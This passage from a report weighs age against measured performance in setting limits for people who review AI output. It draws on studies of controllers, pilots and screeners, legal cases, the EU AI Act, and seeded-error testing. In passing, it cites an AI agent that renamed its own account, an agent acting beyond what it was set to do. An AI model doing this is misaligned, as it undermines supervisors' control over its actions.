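Age explained only 4% of the variation in test scores and 2% in ratings. If the scores follow a bell curve, nearly a quarter of the controllers over 50 scored above the youngest group's average. An organisation that judged controllers by age alone would therefore be wrong about many of them.

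### Pilots with more expertise

Joy Taylor and colleagues tested 118 pilots aged 40 to 69 in a flight simulator once a year for three years. Each test took 75 minutes in the morning and another 75 in the afternoon, according to NEJM Clinician. The pilots had to follow instructions from air traffic control, avoid other aircraft, watch for instrument emergencies and land in difficult conditions. The researchers divided the pilots into three levels of expertise based on their official ratings.

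At the first test, older pilots did worse than younger ones, and pilots with more expertise did better than those with less. In Scientific American's *Gray Skies*, Taylor describes expertise as an "additive factor", which is weaker than full compensation. If aging from 45 to 65 lowered a pilot's score by 8 points and high expertise raised it by 10 points at any age, an expert of 65 would score 2 points above a non-expert of 45 but 8 points below an expert of 45. If expertise fully compensated for aging, the age gap would be smaller among experts.

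Overall scores fell over the three years, but less among older pilots than younger ones. The American Academy of Neurology reports that older pilots also improved more at avoiding traffic. Practice may explain this, if older pilots had more to gain from getting used to the simulator. Pilots with higher ratings declined less at every age, which is better evidence that expertise protects performance. However, pilots who earn advanced ratings may differ from others in ability as well as training.

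Basic cognitive abilities still matter in experienced pilots. *Initial cognitive performance predicts longitudinal aviator performance* (2011) followed 276 pilots aged 40 to 77, who took about four yearly tests on average. Their initial cognitive test results helped predict how they later performed in a flight simulator.

### Older recreational pilots missed more unexpected events

Coffey, Herdman and colleagues (2007), in *Age-Related Changes in Detecting Unexpected Air Traffic and Instrument Malfunctions*, tested pilots on a task closer to reviewing. Seven pilots averaging 24 years old and seven averaging 66 each flew two 25-minute simulated flights. Eight times in each flight, another aircraft appeared nearby or an instrument froze, and the pilot had to press a button when they noticed. Aircraft stayed in view for two minutes, and instruments stayed frozen for four.

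Older pilots missed substantially more of these events. The test statistics imply a gap of about 1.7 standard deviations, although a study of 14 people can easily exaggerate an effect. Greater experience didn't protect the older pilots, who had flown an average of 1,115 hours, compared with 196 for the younger ones. However, they had flown less in the previous six months (16 hours compared with 41).

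One of the two flights had turbulence, poor visibility and few landmarks. Pilots in both age groups held their altitude less well on that flight, but neither the number of missed events nor the age gap changed significantly. This is only weak evidence against premise 3 because there were so few pilots.

The older pilots held their altitude as well as the younger ones did, so they seem to have kept up the main task of flying the aircraft while missing other things. This fits Hardy and Parasuraman's review, which found the clearest age differences in a secondary task, communicating with air traffic control. It also fits Textor's taxi experiment, in which older adults maintained their accuracy but responded to fewer call signs.

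### Older baggage screeners detected fewer threats

Riegelnig and Schwaninger (2006) tested airport screeners aged 24 to 65, who looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Older screeners were worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones. After the researchers accounted for hours on the job, the correlation between age and this ability, called sensitivity, was −0.32 among 308 people who screened cabin baggage and −0.35 among 84 who screened hold baggage.

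Age was not significantly related to the criterion in either group. The older screeners are therefore more like reviewer D from the first section, who had lower sensitivity, than like the lenient reviewer C.

In 2010, Schwaninger and colleagues reported two experiments, one with 308 screeners, who were probably the same people, and one with 155 screeners aged 20 to 61. The second used a recognition test common in airport screening. Detection declined with age in both experiments, and more years on the job did not remove the decline, but the older screeners still performed well.

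Koller and colleagues found the same pattern in 193 screeners, who saw each image for at most ten seconds. Older screeners were less accurate and slower. Once the researchers accounted for age, years on the job had no significant relationship with accuracy.

Computer training made a much bigger difference than years on the job. The training program shows baggage screeners images of bags with hidden threats, which get harder as the screeners improve. Ghylin and colleagues studied 416 screeners and found that training explained about 50% of the variation in sensitivity, while age explained about 1%. They concluded that proper training can more than make up for the effects of age.

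A trained baggage screener of 60 usually beats an untrained one of 30, but that doesn't mean training closes the gap between trained screeners of different ages. Koller and colleagues found that training helped older and younger screeners by similar amounts, which would leave the gap unchanged.

Age can explain more than 1% of the variation in screeners' performance. Riegelnig and Schwaninger cite that figure when they call the effect small, but their own correlations imply 10% to 12%. Koller and colleagues attribute about 18% to age and 35% to six months of training. Ghylin and colleagues gave each screener only 40 images, so chance may have hidden part of the age effect.

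Older baggage screeners sometimes outperform younger ones because they have trained more. Bolfing, Halbherr and Schwaninger (2008), in *How Image Based Factors and Human Factors Contribute to Threat Detection Performance*, tested 90 screeners on 2,048 images. Older screeners detected slightly more threats than younger ones, but they had spent more hours on computer training. Among screeners with equal training, the older ones detected fewer threats.

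Being 16 years older, about one standard deviation in this group, went with a fall of 0.26 standard deviations in detection. One standard deviation more training (on a logarithmic scale, so that early hours count most) went with a rise of 0.93 standard deviations. If the training itself causes the improvement, an older screener would need only about 0.28 standard deviations more of it to make up for 16 years of age. But keen or able screeners may choose to train more, in which case the benefit of extra training is smaller than this.

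### Time per item

Long experience seemed to help controllers more than screeners. Nobody has directly tested why, so the explanations have to come from comparing the two jobs.

One difference is how much time people have for each decision. Ghylin and colleagues and Koller and colleagues used a version of the search model from earlier sections:

d(t) = m × [1 − exp(−(t − r)/T)]

As before, T sets how slow the search is, and r is the time spent on everything except searching, which for a screener includes deciding what an object is. The new quantity, m, is the share of threats the screener would catch with unlimited time. More time brings detection closer to m but can't raise m. A screener who doesn't know what a stun gun looks like in an X-ray image may look straight at one and pass the bag.

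Suppose a younger reviewer has a ceiling of 80%, with r at 0.5 minutes and T at 1.86. An older reviewer knows more about the subject and has a ceiling of 95%, but takes 20% longer over everything, so r is 0.6 and T is 2.24. (All of these values are invented.)

| Minutes per output | Younger reviewer catches | Older reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 16% |
| 2 | 44% | 44% |
| 3 | 59% | 63% |
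| 5 | 73% | 82% |
| 10 | 80% | 94% |

The faster reviewer catches more errors when there are less than two minutes for each output, and the more knowledgeable one catches more when there is more time. If real review works like this, a higher review volume could turn an older reviewer's advantage into a disadvantage by leaving less time for each output.

A screener has a few seconds per bag, which leaves little time to reason about it. Controllers also work fast, but a conflict between two aircraft usually takes minutes to develop, and an experienced controller can anticipate it.

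### New targets, feedback and useful knowledge

Screeners also have to find things they have rarely or never seen. Koller and colleagues found that age made no significant difference to the share of knives people caught and only a small difference for guns. The difference was larger for bombs and for miscellaneous threats such as stun guns and gas sprays, which are unfamiliar outside the job. But age reduced overall sensitivity for every type of threat, including knives, so familiarity doesn't explain all of the age difference.

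The age gap in performance can be very large when a complex task is entirely new. Prevratil, Charness and Boot (2024), in *Exploring Deliberate Practice to Reduce Age-Related Performance Differences in a Complex Task*, taught a video game called Space Fortress to 28 people averaging 19 years old and 24 averaging 71. The older group scored 1.45 standard deviations lower. Poor strategy, such as holding the controls down for too long, seemed to explain part of the difference, and teaching might correct it. The younger group may also have played more video games.

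Controllers also get better feedback than screeners. A controller can see within minutes whether an instruction kept two aircraft apart, but a screener who misses a real knife will usually never find out. In the training program, screeners learn at once whether an answer was right. This could be why hours of training predicted detection so much better than years on the job did. But screeners also saw many more threats in the program than they would at work, and the studies can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of seeing more threats.

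Finally, controllers can use more of what they know than screeners can. Controllers learn the routes, the aircraft and the usual problems of their airspace, and traffic is similar from day to day. Screeners can predict little about one passenger's bag from the one before. They mostly learn how objects look, and using that knowledge depends on eyesight, which also declines with age. Poorer eyesight may therefore explain some of the age gap among screeners, and a better display might reduce that gap.

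### Three kinds of AI review

The table compares three kinds of AI review on these four features. The comparison is an inference from the task descriptions, and no study has tested whether age differences follow this pattern.

| | Rapid content checks | Expert document review | Supervising several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Approving AI-written product descriptions | A lawyer checking an AI-drafted contract | A developer with five agents running |
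| Time per decision | Seconds | Minutes or hours | Varies, and the agents set much of the pace |
| Familiar errors | Some | Many, if they concern the subject | Few |
| Feedback on misses | Rare | Sometimes, but often late | When a run visibly fails |
| Use of knowledge | Little | A lot | Some |
| Closest comparison | Baggage screeners | Controllers, but with more time | Pilots watching for unexpected events |

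Older reviewers seem most likely to miss more errors than younger ones when they have to check content rapidly. Training with deliberately planted errors and immediate feedback would probably help reviewers of every age, but years on the job without feedback might help very little.

Expert document reviewers have the most time to use their knowledge to make up for slower processing, though knowledge helps less with noticing that one page of a contract contradicts another. An older lawyer with an unrealistic quota could lose this advantage altogether, as in the two-minute example.

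Supervising AI agents resembles air traffic control in that one person tracks several things that move at their own pace. Aircraft follow known routes and procedures, which controllers spend years learning, but an agent can fail in ways nobody expected, like the one that renamed its own account. A supervisor without familiar patterns to rely on has to hold more in working memory. The recreational pilots are therefore a worrying comparison, because they had long experience of flying and still missed unexpected events while busy with something else.

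### Experience with the subject and experience with AI

A 60-year-old radiologist may have read scans for thirty years but has checked AI-drafted reports for a few years at most. Hardly anyone has decades of experience reviewing AI output, though many people have that much experience in its subject matter.

Thirty years of reading scans should help a radiologist notice that an AI draft has missed a small bleed. It may help less when the draft compares today's scan with an earlier one that doesn't exist, because human colleagues rarely invent a scan. Experience with colleagues could mislead a radiologist who has learned that a clear, detailed report usually comes from someone careful.

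AI systems also change every few months, so a reviewer who has learned where one version tends to go wrong may have to learn again with the next. Air traffic controllers have much longer to learn how aircraft behave. A younger radiologist also has to relearn where each new version goes wrong, probably a little faster than an older colleague, but with fewer years of scans to draw on.

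## Setting a reviewer's limit by age or by measured performance

An organisation can base a reviewer's workload limit on their age or on how many errors they catch at different volumes. Using age takes minutes, because the organisation already has everyone's date of birth, while measuring performance takes weeks or months.

### The retirement age for air traffic controllers

American air traffic controllers generally must retire in the month they turn 56. The U.S. Code (2018) lets the Secretary of Transportation exempt controllers with "exceptional skills and experience" until they turn 61. The rule dates from the early 1970s. Witnesses told Congress that stress and shift work would burn controllers out and that older controllers could not make accurate decisions quickly, according to GovExec's *To fix air traffic controller shortage, Congress proposes changing retirement limits* (2025).

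An age limit costs almost nothing to run and requires no tests. It treats everyone of the same age alike, and controllers and managers can plan for it decades ahead. It also works when nobody has noticed a controller's decline or when colleagues don't want to report it.

The evidence for making air traffic controllers retire at 56 is weak, though. GovExec describes a 2005 FAA report on errors that controllers made between 1997 and 2003. The report didn't support the idea that older controllers were at greater risk of error, and called for the government to re-examine the retirement age. The rule is also hard to evaluate because few controllers work past 56, and those who do have an exemption for exceptional skill, so error records can't show how an ordinary controller would do at 60.

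The age limit also removes experienced people during a shortage of about 3,000 controllers. In 2025 the Transportation Secretary offered controllers 20% bonuses for staying and exemptions from the age limit. The controllers' union, NATCA (2025), doubted that this would help much, because only 49 controllers were due to turn 56 in the following year. But nearly 400 controllers who could have retired stayed on because of the bonuses, according to the FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026-2028*. Many of them were presumably under 56, since most controllers retire before they have to.

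Switzerland is raising its air traffic controllers' retirement age from 56 or 59 to at least 60. The air navigation company and the controllers' representatives first commissioned research on working conditions and on the cognitive abilities of controllers of different ages. In January 2024 they agreed to carry out the research's 17 recommendations, according to *Scientific Evaluation of the Impact of an Increase in the Retirement Age*.

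A lower workload limit is a much milder measure than compulsory retirement. An organisation might let reviewers check 120 outputs a day until age 55 and 100 after that. If it chose the wrong age, it would lose some reviewing capacity but keep the reviewer.

### How many reviewers an age rule would misjudge

Suppose ability follows a bell curve with the same spread in both age groups, and that 90% of younger reviewers meet the organisation's standard at full volume. The table shows how older reviewers would compare, using four of the age gaps from earlier sections.

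| Where the gap comes from | Gap, d | Older reviewers above the younger average | Older reviewers below the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence span, working ages | 0.29 | 39% | 16% |
| 1-back task, laboratory ages | 0.50 | 31% | 22% |
| Processing speed, working ages | 0.63 | 26% | 26% |
| 2-back task, laboratory ages | 0.97 | 17% | 38% |

In an organisation with 100 younger and 100 older reviewers and a gap of 0.5, 10 of the younger reviewers and 22 of the older ones would fall below the standard at full volume. Lowering the limit for everyone in the older group would help those 22, but it would also restrict 78 who were meeting the standard and do nothing about the 10 younger reviewers. Even with a gap of 0.97, it would restrict 62 older reviewers unnecessarily.

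These gaps come from tests of memory and speed. The gap in how many errors reviewers catch could be smaller, because knowledge helps, or larger, if the work is close to the limit of what people can do. But age alone would sort reviewers well only if the age groups overlapped far less than they do in any of these rows.

An age rule also stays the same when the work changes. If a new AI system makes errors that are harder to spot, a limit of 100 outputs a day for reviewers over 55 may become too high, and so may the limit for everyone else.

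### What American law allows

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects American workers aged 40 and over, but it lets an employer use age when age is a "bona fide occupational qualification". Fisher Phillips' *Healthcare Employers Beware* explains that this means the age requirement must be reasonably necessary to the normal operation of the particular business. Congress set the retirement age for air traffic controllers, so a private employer can't rely on that rule and would have to defend its own age limit.

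The most important current dispute is over Yale New Haven Hospital's requirement that doctors aged 70 and over take eye and neuropsychological tests every two years to keep practising there. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination laws, sued in February 2020. It alleges that the tests discriminate by age and violate the Americans with Disabilities Act, which lets employers require medical examinations only if they are job-related and consistent with business necessity.

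Colvin (2026) reports in *Yale New Haven Hospital can’t ditch lawsuit over age-biased physician test* that on 23 October 2026 the court refused both sides' requests to decide the case without a trial. The two sides agree that age is the single best indicator of cognitive decline and that decline can be hard to detect, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *EEOC Lawsuit Against Yale for Age Discrimination Will Proceed* (2026). They disagree about whether the tests are vital to patient safety and whether they are too broad. A trial will have to settle whether being 70 can legitimately be used as a proxy for being unsafe.

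The hospital argues that assessing older doctors individually would be "impossible or highly impractical". An organisation that reviews AI output could not easily argue the same, because it can plant errors in any reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer catches.

An age policy also needs supporting evidence. In 2022 the EEOC told the court that the hospital had admitted it lacked evidence that its policy made patients safer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Yale Lacks Proof Testing Older Doctors Aided Safety, EEOC Says* (2022). Fisher Phillips advises health employers to be cautious about policies based only on age, citing a lack of high-quality data showing that older doctors make more errors. That slightly overstates the lack of evidence on patient outcomes, because Tsugawa and colleagues found higher mortality among patients of older hospital doctors, though not when those doctors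 treated many patients.

Other health employers have settled. Scripps Clinic Medical Group, which made doctors leave at 75, agreed to pay nearly $7 million (The Hospitalist). Hennepin Healthcare dropped its cognitive screening of doctors and nurses aged 70 and over and agreed to pay $1,000 to each person who claims to have been affected (*Minnesota health system agrees to stop age-related screenings of older physicians*, Becker's Hospital Review).

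None of these cases concerned a workload limit. But a lower limit for older reviewers would treat them differently because of age, and it could harm those whose pay or promotion depends on output. A performance test that everyone takes is easier to defend. If older reviewers fail it more often, though, they can challenge it, and the employer then has to show that it used a reasonable factor other than age.

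### What EU law allows, and what the AI Act requires

Directive 2000/78, the EU's main law on age discrimination at work, lets member states permit an age rule if the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it, or if the job genuinely requires a characteristic related to age.

In *Prigge* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that flying requires physical abilities that decline with age. But it ruled that a collective agreement could not end Lufthansa pilots' employment at 60, because German and international rules let pilots fly until 65 with some restrictions. In 2017 it upheld the limit of 65 for commercial pilots. Safety can therefore justify an age limit in the EU, but an employer would need a good reason to set a stricter limit than the rest of its industry.

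The EU's AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk AI systems to be able to watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's outputs, and disregard, override or reverse them (summarised in Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*). The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

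The Act sets no maximum number of outputs per reviewer and no age limit. Mitchell and colleagues criticise governance frameworks in general for including little on whether overseers can realistically do what is required of them at each decision. An organisation could give a well-trained reviewer 400 drafts a day without breaking any numerical rule in the Act, but it would struggle to show that the reviewer could interpret each one.

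These duties have not started yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The later date therefore applies to many hospital systems.

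The Act also classifies AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk. An organisation that used AI to set each reviewer's limit might therefore need human oversight of that system too.

### How airports measure screeners

Most airports routinely test screeners with a method called threat image projection. Software adds fictional threats, like those in the four-month baggage trial, to 1% to 4% of the X-ray images of real bags. Airports typically calculate every screener's catch rate twice a year.

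Buser examined whether these figures are good enough to judge individuals, using four years of data from one airport on 728 screeners and about 1.2 million inserted threats. To test reliability, the researchers randomly split each screener's threats into two halves and calculated a catch rate for each half. If the figures reflect real differences between screeners, those who do well on one half should also do well on the other. A reliability of 0 means the halves are unrelated, and 1 means they agree perfectly.

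About 100 inserted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. Buser recommends at least 0.8 if the result has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining. A workload limit has consequences, so the higher figure should apply to it. The Spearman–Brown formula shows how many more threats that takes:

ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the current reliability and ρₖ is the reliability with k times as many threats. Raising the reliability from 0.7 to 0.8 requires k = 1.71, or about 171 threats.

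The number of threats needed to reach 0.7 also grew over time, from 92 in the first six months to 205 in the last six. Screeners' catch rates had risen and become more alike, which made the remaining differences harder to measure. Some screeners may also have memorised the images, so Buser suggests regularly replacing some of the images, for example 10% a year.

The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners who caught more of the inserted images were more likely to catch these too. But screeners caught a larger share of the inserted images than of the real items. Buser cites research that found a third of inserted images look unrealistic, so screeners may recognise some of them as fakes.

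If a colleague adds a wrong dose to an AI draft by hand, the sentence containing it may read differently from the rest, and a reviewer could notice the change in style without checking any doses.

In the airport screener study that found the strongest effect of age, age explained about 18% of the variation in detection. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a screener's catch rate on 10 to 20 inserted threats would explain about as much. With 50 threats, the reliability would be between about 0.4 and 0.6, so roughly half of the variation in catch rates would reflect real differences between people. Applying these figures to reviewers of AI output assumes that they differ from one another as much as the screeners did, which nobody has measured. If that assumption is roughly right, an organisation could learn more about a reviewer's ability to catch errors from two weeks of seeded errors than from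 the reviewer's age.

### Finding a reviewer's limit step by step

A hospital could adapt the airport method to a doctor who checks AI drafts:

1. Choose the required rate and decide which errors count. The hospital might require doctors to catch 80% of errors that could harm a patient, and leave spelling mistakes out.
2. Collect the seeded errors. Real mistakes from earlier AI drafts are best, after experts with plenty of time have confirmed them. They should include errors that contradict the patient's record as well as errors that are visible in the draft itself.
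3. Plant the errors in about 3% of the queue, and have the software block each planted draft after the doctor's decision so that no patient receives it. The doctor should know that planted errors exist, but not where they are.
4. Record misses and false alarms. The software can count the misses. For false alarms, a second doctor has to recheck a sample of the drafts that the first one flagged.
5. Start at a comfortable volume, such as 80 drafts a day, and raise it in stages to 100, 120 and 140. The hospital should hold each stage for several weeks and have a second doctor check the drafts while the volume is above the current level.
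6. Set the limit at the highest volume at which the doctor still catches 80%. Test again after any major change to the AI system.

If doctors may use a chatbot to help them check drafts, the hospital also needs to know which planted errors the chatbot finds by itself. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem for job tests in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. Someone who only pastes the task into an AI system can score as well as a skilled user, in which case the score measures the AI system. They recommend running the AI system alone on each item before using the item in a test, and again whenever the model changes.

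If a doctor catches fewer errors at 140 drafts a day, the false alarms in step 4 help show whether the doctor has become more lenient or can no longer examine each draft properly.

Even then, the choice of formula can mislead. Sterchi and colleagues told 31 baggage screeners to flag bags more readily than usual. Their d′ fell, but dₐ, the alternative measure from the first section, stayed the same. A hospital that tells doctors to be more suspicious and then tracks only d′ could wrongly conclude that their ability has declined.

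### How many seeded errors it takes

If a doctor catches 40 of 50 seeded errors, or 80%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 11 percentage points, so the doctor's true rate could easily be 70% or 90%. With 100 seeded errors, the margin is still about 8 points.

That makes 50 seeded errors a poor basis for a strict cut-off. The table shows how often a hospital would lower a doctor's limit under two possible rules, depending on the doctor's true catch rate.

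| Rule, with 50 seeded errors | True rate 80% | True rate 70% | True rate 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the limit if the doctor catches fewer than 40 | 42% | 92% | Over 99% |
| Lower the limit if the doctor catches fewer than 35 | 3% | 43% | 90% |

Under the stricter rule, 42% of doctors whose true rate meets the standard would lose part of their workload by chance. The looser rule would almost never reduce these doctors' workload, but it misses more than half of the doctors whose true rate is 70%.

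Comparing catch rates at two volumes is even harder. To have an 80% chance of telling a catch rate of 80% from one of 70%, the hospital needs about 290 seeded errors at each volume. A doctor who checks 120 drafts a day, 3% of them with a seeded error, sees 3.6 seeded errors a day and would take 81 working days to reach 290. Testing four volumes would take more than a year, and by then the hospital would probably have changed its AI system.

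Planting errors more often would make the measurement faster, but it could make the doctor more alert than usual and so set the limit too high.

A better solution is to pool everyone's results and set a common limit. If 20 doctors each check 50 seeded errors at a given volume, the hospital has 1,000 results, and the margin of error for the group's average is about 2.5 percentage points. The hospital can then use individual results to look for large problems, since distinguishing an 80% detection rate from a 60% one takes only about 80 seeded errors per condition, or 22 working days at the same pace.

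A common limit, like an age limit, will be too high for some doctors and too low for others. However, the hospital would base it on doctors' measured performance at the work, and could adjust it for anyone of any age whose results clearly differ from the rest. In a large enough organisation, the pooled results could also show whether older reviewers lose more accuracy than younger ones as volume rises, which no study seems to have tested.

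### Reminders

An organisation can also make the work easier for everyone. *Reminders Eliminate Age-Related Declines in Prospective Memory* (Ball, Peper and Robison, 2024) provides the best evidence that this can help older people in particular. Prospective memory means remembering to do something later, such as buying milk on the way home.

In the main experiment, 44 students averaging 21 years old and 37 adults averaging 67.5 saw one word at a time and judged how many syllables it had. They also had to press the space bar whenever a word belonged to a category they had memorised, such as fruit. Sometimes they had one category to remember and sometimes four. The categories stayed at the top of the screen as a reminder in half the blocks, and unrelated words appeared there in the other half.

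With one category, older and younger adults did about equally well. With four categories and no reminder, older adults caught fewer of the words, a difference of about 0.54 standard deviations, estimated from the test statistics. With four categories and a reminder, the age difference was not significant. Eye tracking showed that older adults looked at the reminders more often than younger adults, which probably explains why they caught up.

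The result is promising but tentative, partly because each block contained only four words to catch. Older adults benefited significantly more from reminders overall, but the test of whether this extra benefit was specific to four categories was not significant (p = 0.097). A small age difference could also have remained with the reminders. In another experiment, people looked for specific words, such as "peach", instead of categories. There was no age difference even without reminders, and both groups benefited equally from them.

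Ball and colleagues also describe two earlier studies in which reminders helped older and younger adults by similar amounts, leaving the age gap unchanged. In both, older adults used reminders no more than younger adults did, even though they needed them more. In one of the studies, participants had to set up their own reminders, and older adults overestimated how well they would do without any. Ball and colleagues found similar overconfidence when people had four categories and no reminder.

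This suggests always showing a short list of what to look for on reviewers' screens, instead of putting it behind a button they have to decide to press. The list would probably help most with broad instructions such as "look for anything that conflicts with the patient's other drugs", which resemble the categories. A specific instruction, such as checking for one particular drug, is more like looking for the word "peach".

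"High load" in this experiment meant having more things to remember. Everyone had three seconds per word throughout, so the experiment can't show whether reminders would help an older reviewer who has too many outputs to check in the time available. Looking at a list also takes time, which could be a problem at a very fast pace.

### Breaks and single-tasking

In the laboratory, breaks reduced baggage screeners' distress but not their errors. In a four-month airport trial, screeners who could choose when to stop worked for about 35 minutes on average. They said continuing became difficult after about 40 minutes and the ideal session was about half an hour. They reported no more distress than colleagues who changed position after 20 minutes.

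Buser suggests allowing sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. Screeners varied widely in the session length they preferred, so letting reviewers choose when to stop may be better than giving everyone the same timetable. This would work only if stopping didn't force them to check the same number of outputs in less time.

The dual-task experiments support doing one task at a time, since adding a second task worsened older adults' performance more, on average, than younger adults'. A hospital could hold back routine messages while a doctor is checking drafts, and give urgent ones to someone else. This should help doctors of every age, though nobody in those experiments was reviewing AI output.

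### Proposals without direct tests

A minimum time per output would stop reviewers from approving drafts in a few seconds, but it would also limit how many drafts they could check. A reviewer with 360 minutes a day and a three-minute minimum could check at most 120 drafts, and the organisation would have to decide what happens to the rest.

The mammogram readers got faster during a session without missing significantly more cancers, which is a reason for caution about a fixed minimum review time. It would slow people like them down on easy cases and leave less time for difficult ones. A bored reviewer could also open a draft and look at something else until the three minutes were up. A minimum that depends on the draft's length and risk seems more sensible, but it too needs testing.

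Nobody has directly tested written checklists for AI review by age either. Given the reminder experiment, they would plausibly help, but reviewers could also start ticking the boxes by reflex. A checklist on which the doctor must enter the patient's current blood thinner would be harder to complete without looking than one with a box marked "drug interactions checked". It would also take longer, so the hospital should measure the catch rate and the time per draft before and after introducing it.

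Screeners at European airports who reach the 20-minute limit can rotate to another position instead of taking a break, but the fact that airports follow this rule isn't evidence that it improves detection. In AI review, rotating between different kinds of output all day could hurt older reviewers' performance, since older adults have particular difficulty keeping several sets of rules in mind. Switching to non-review work for an hour seems safer than mixing two kinds of review.

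Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating the people who supervise AI agents and training them to recognise fatigue. They also want developers to add points where the supervisor has to stop and think before the agent continues, and displays that help a supervisor who has lost track of the work to catch up. Their position paper draws on earlier research and doesn't test these measures.

They worry most that relying on AI gradually weakens the skills people need to oversee it, so they also want employers to preserve reviewers' knowledge of the underlying work. For example, a radiologist might read some scans each week without an AI draft. This could matter especially for older reviewers, whose knowledge is their main advantage over younger ones. It would also mean they can check fewer drafts, at least in the short run.
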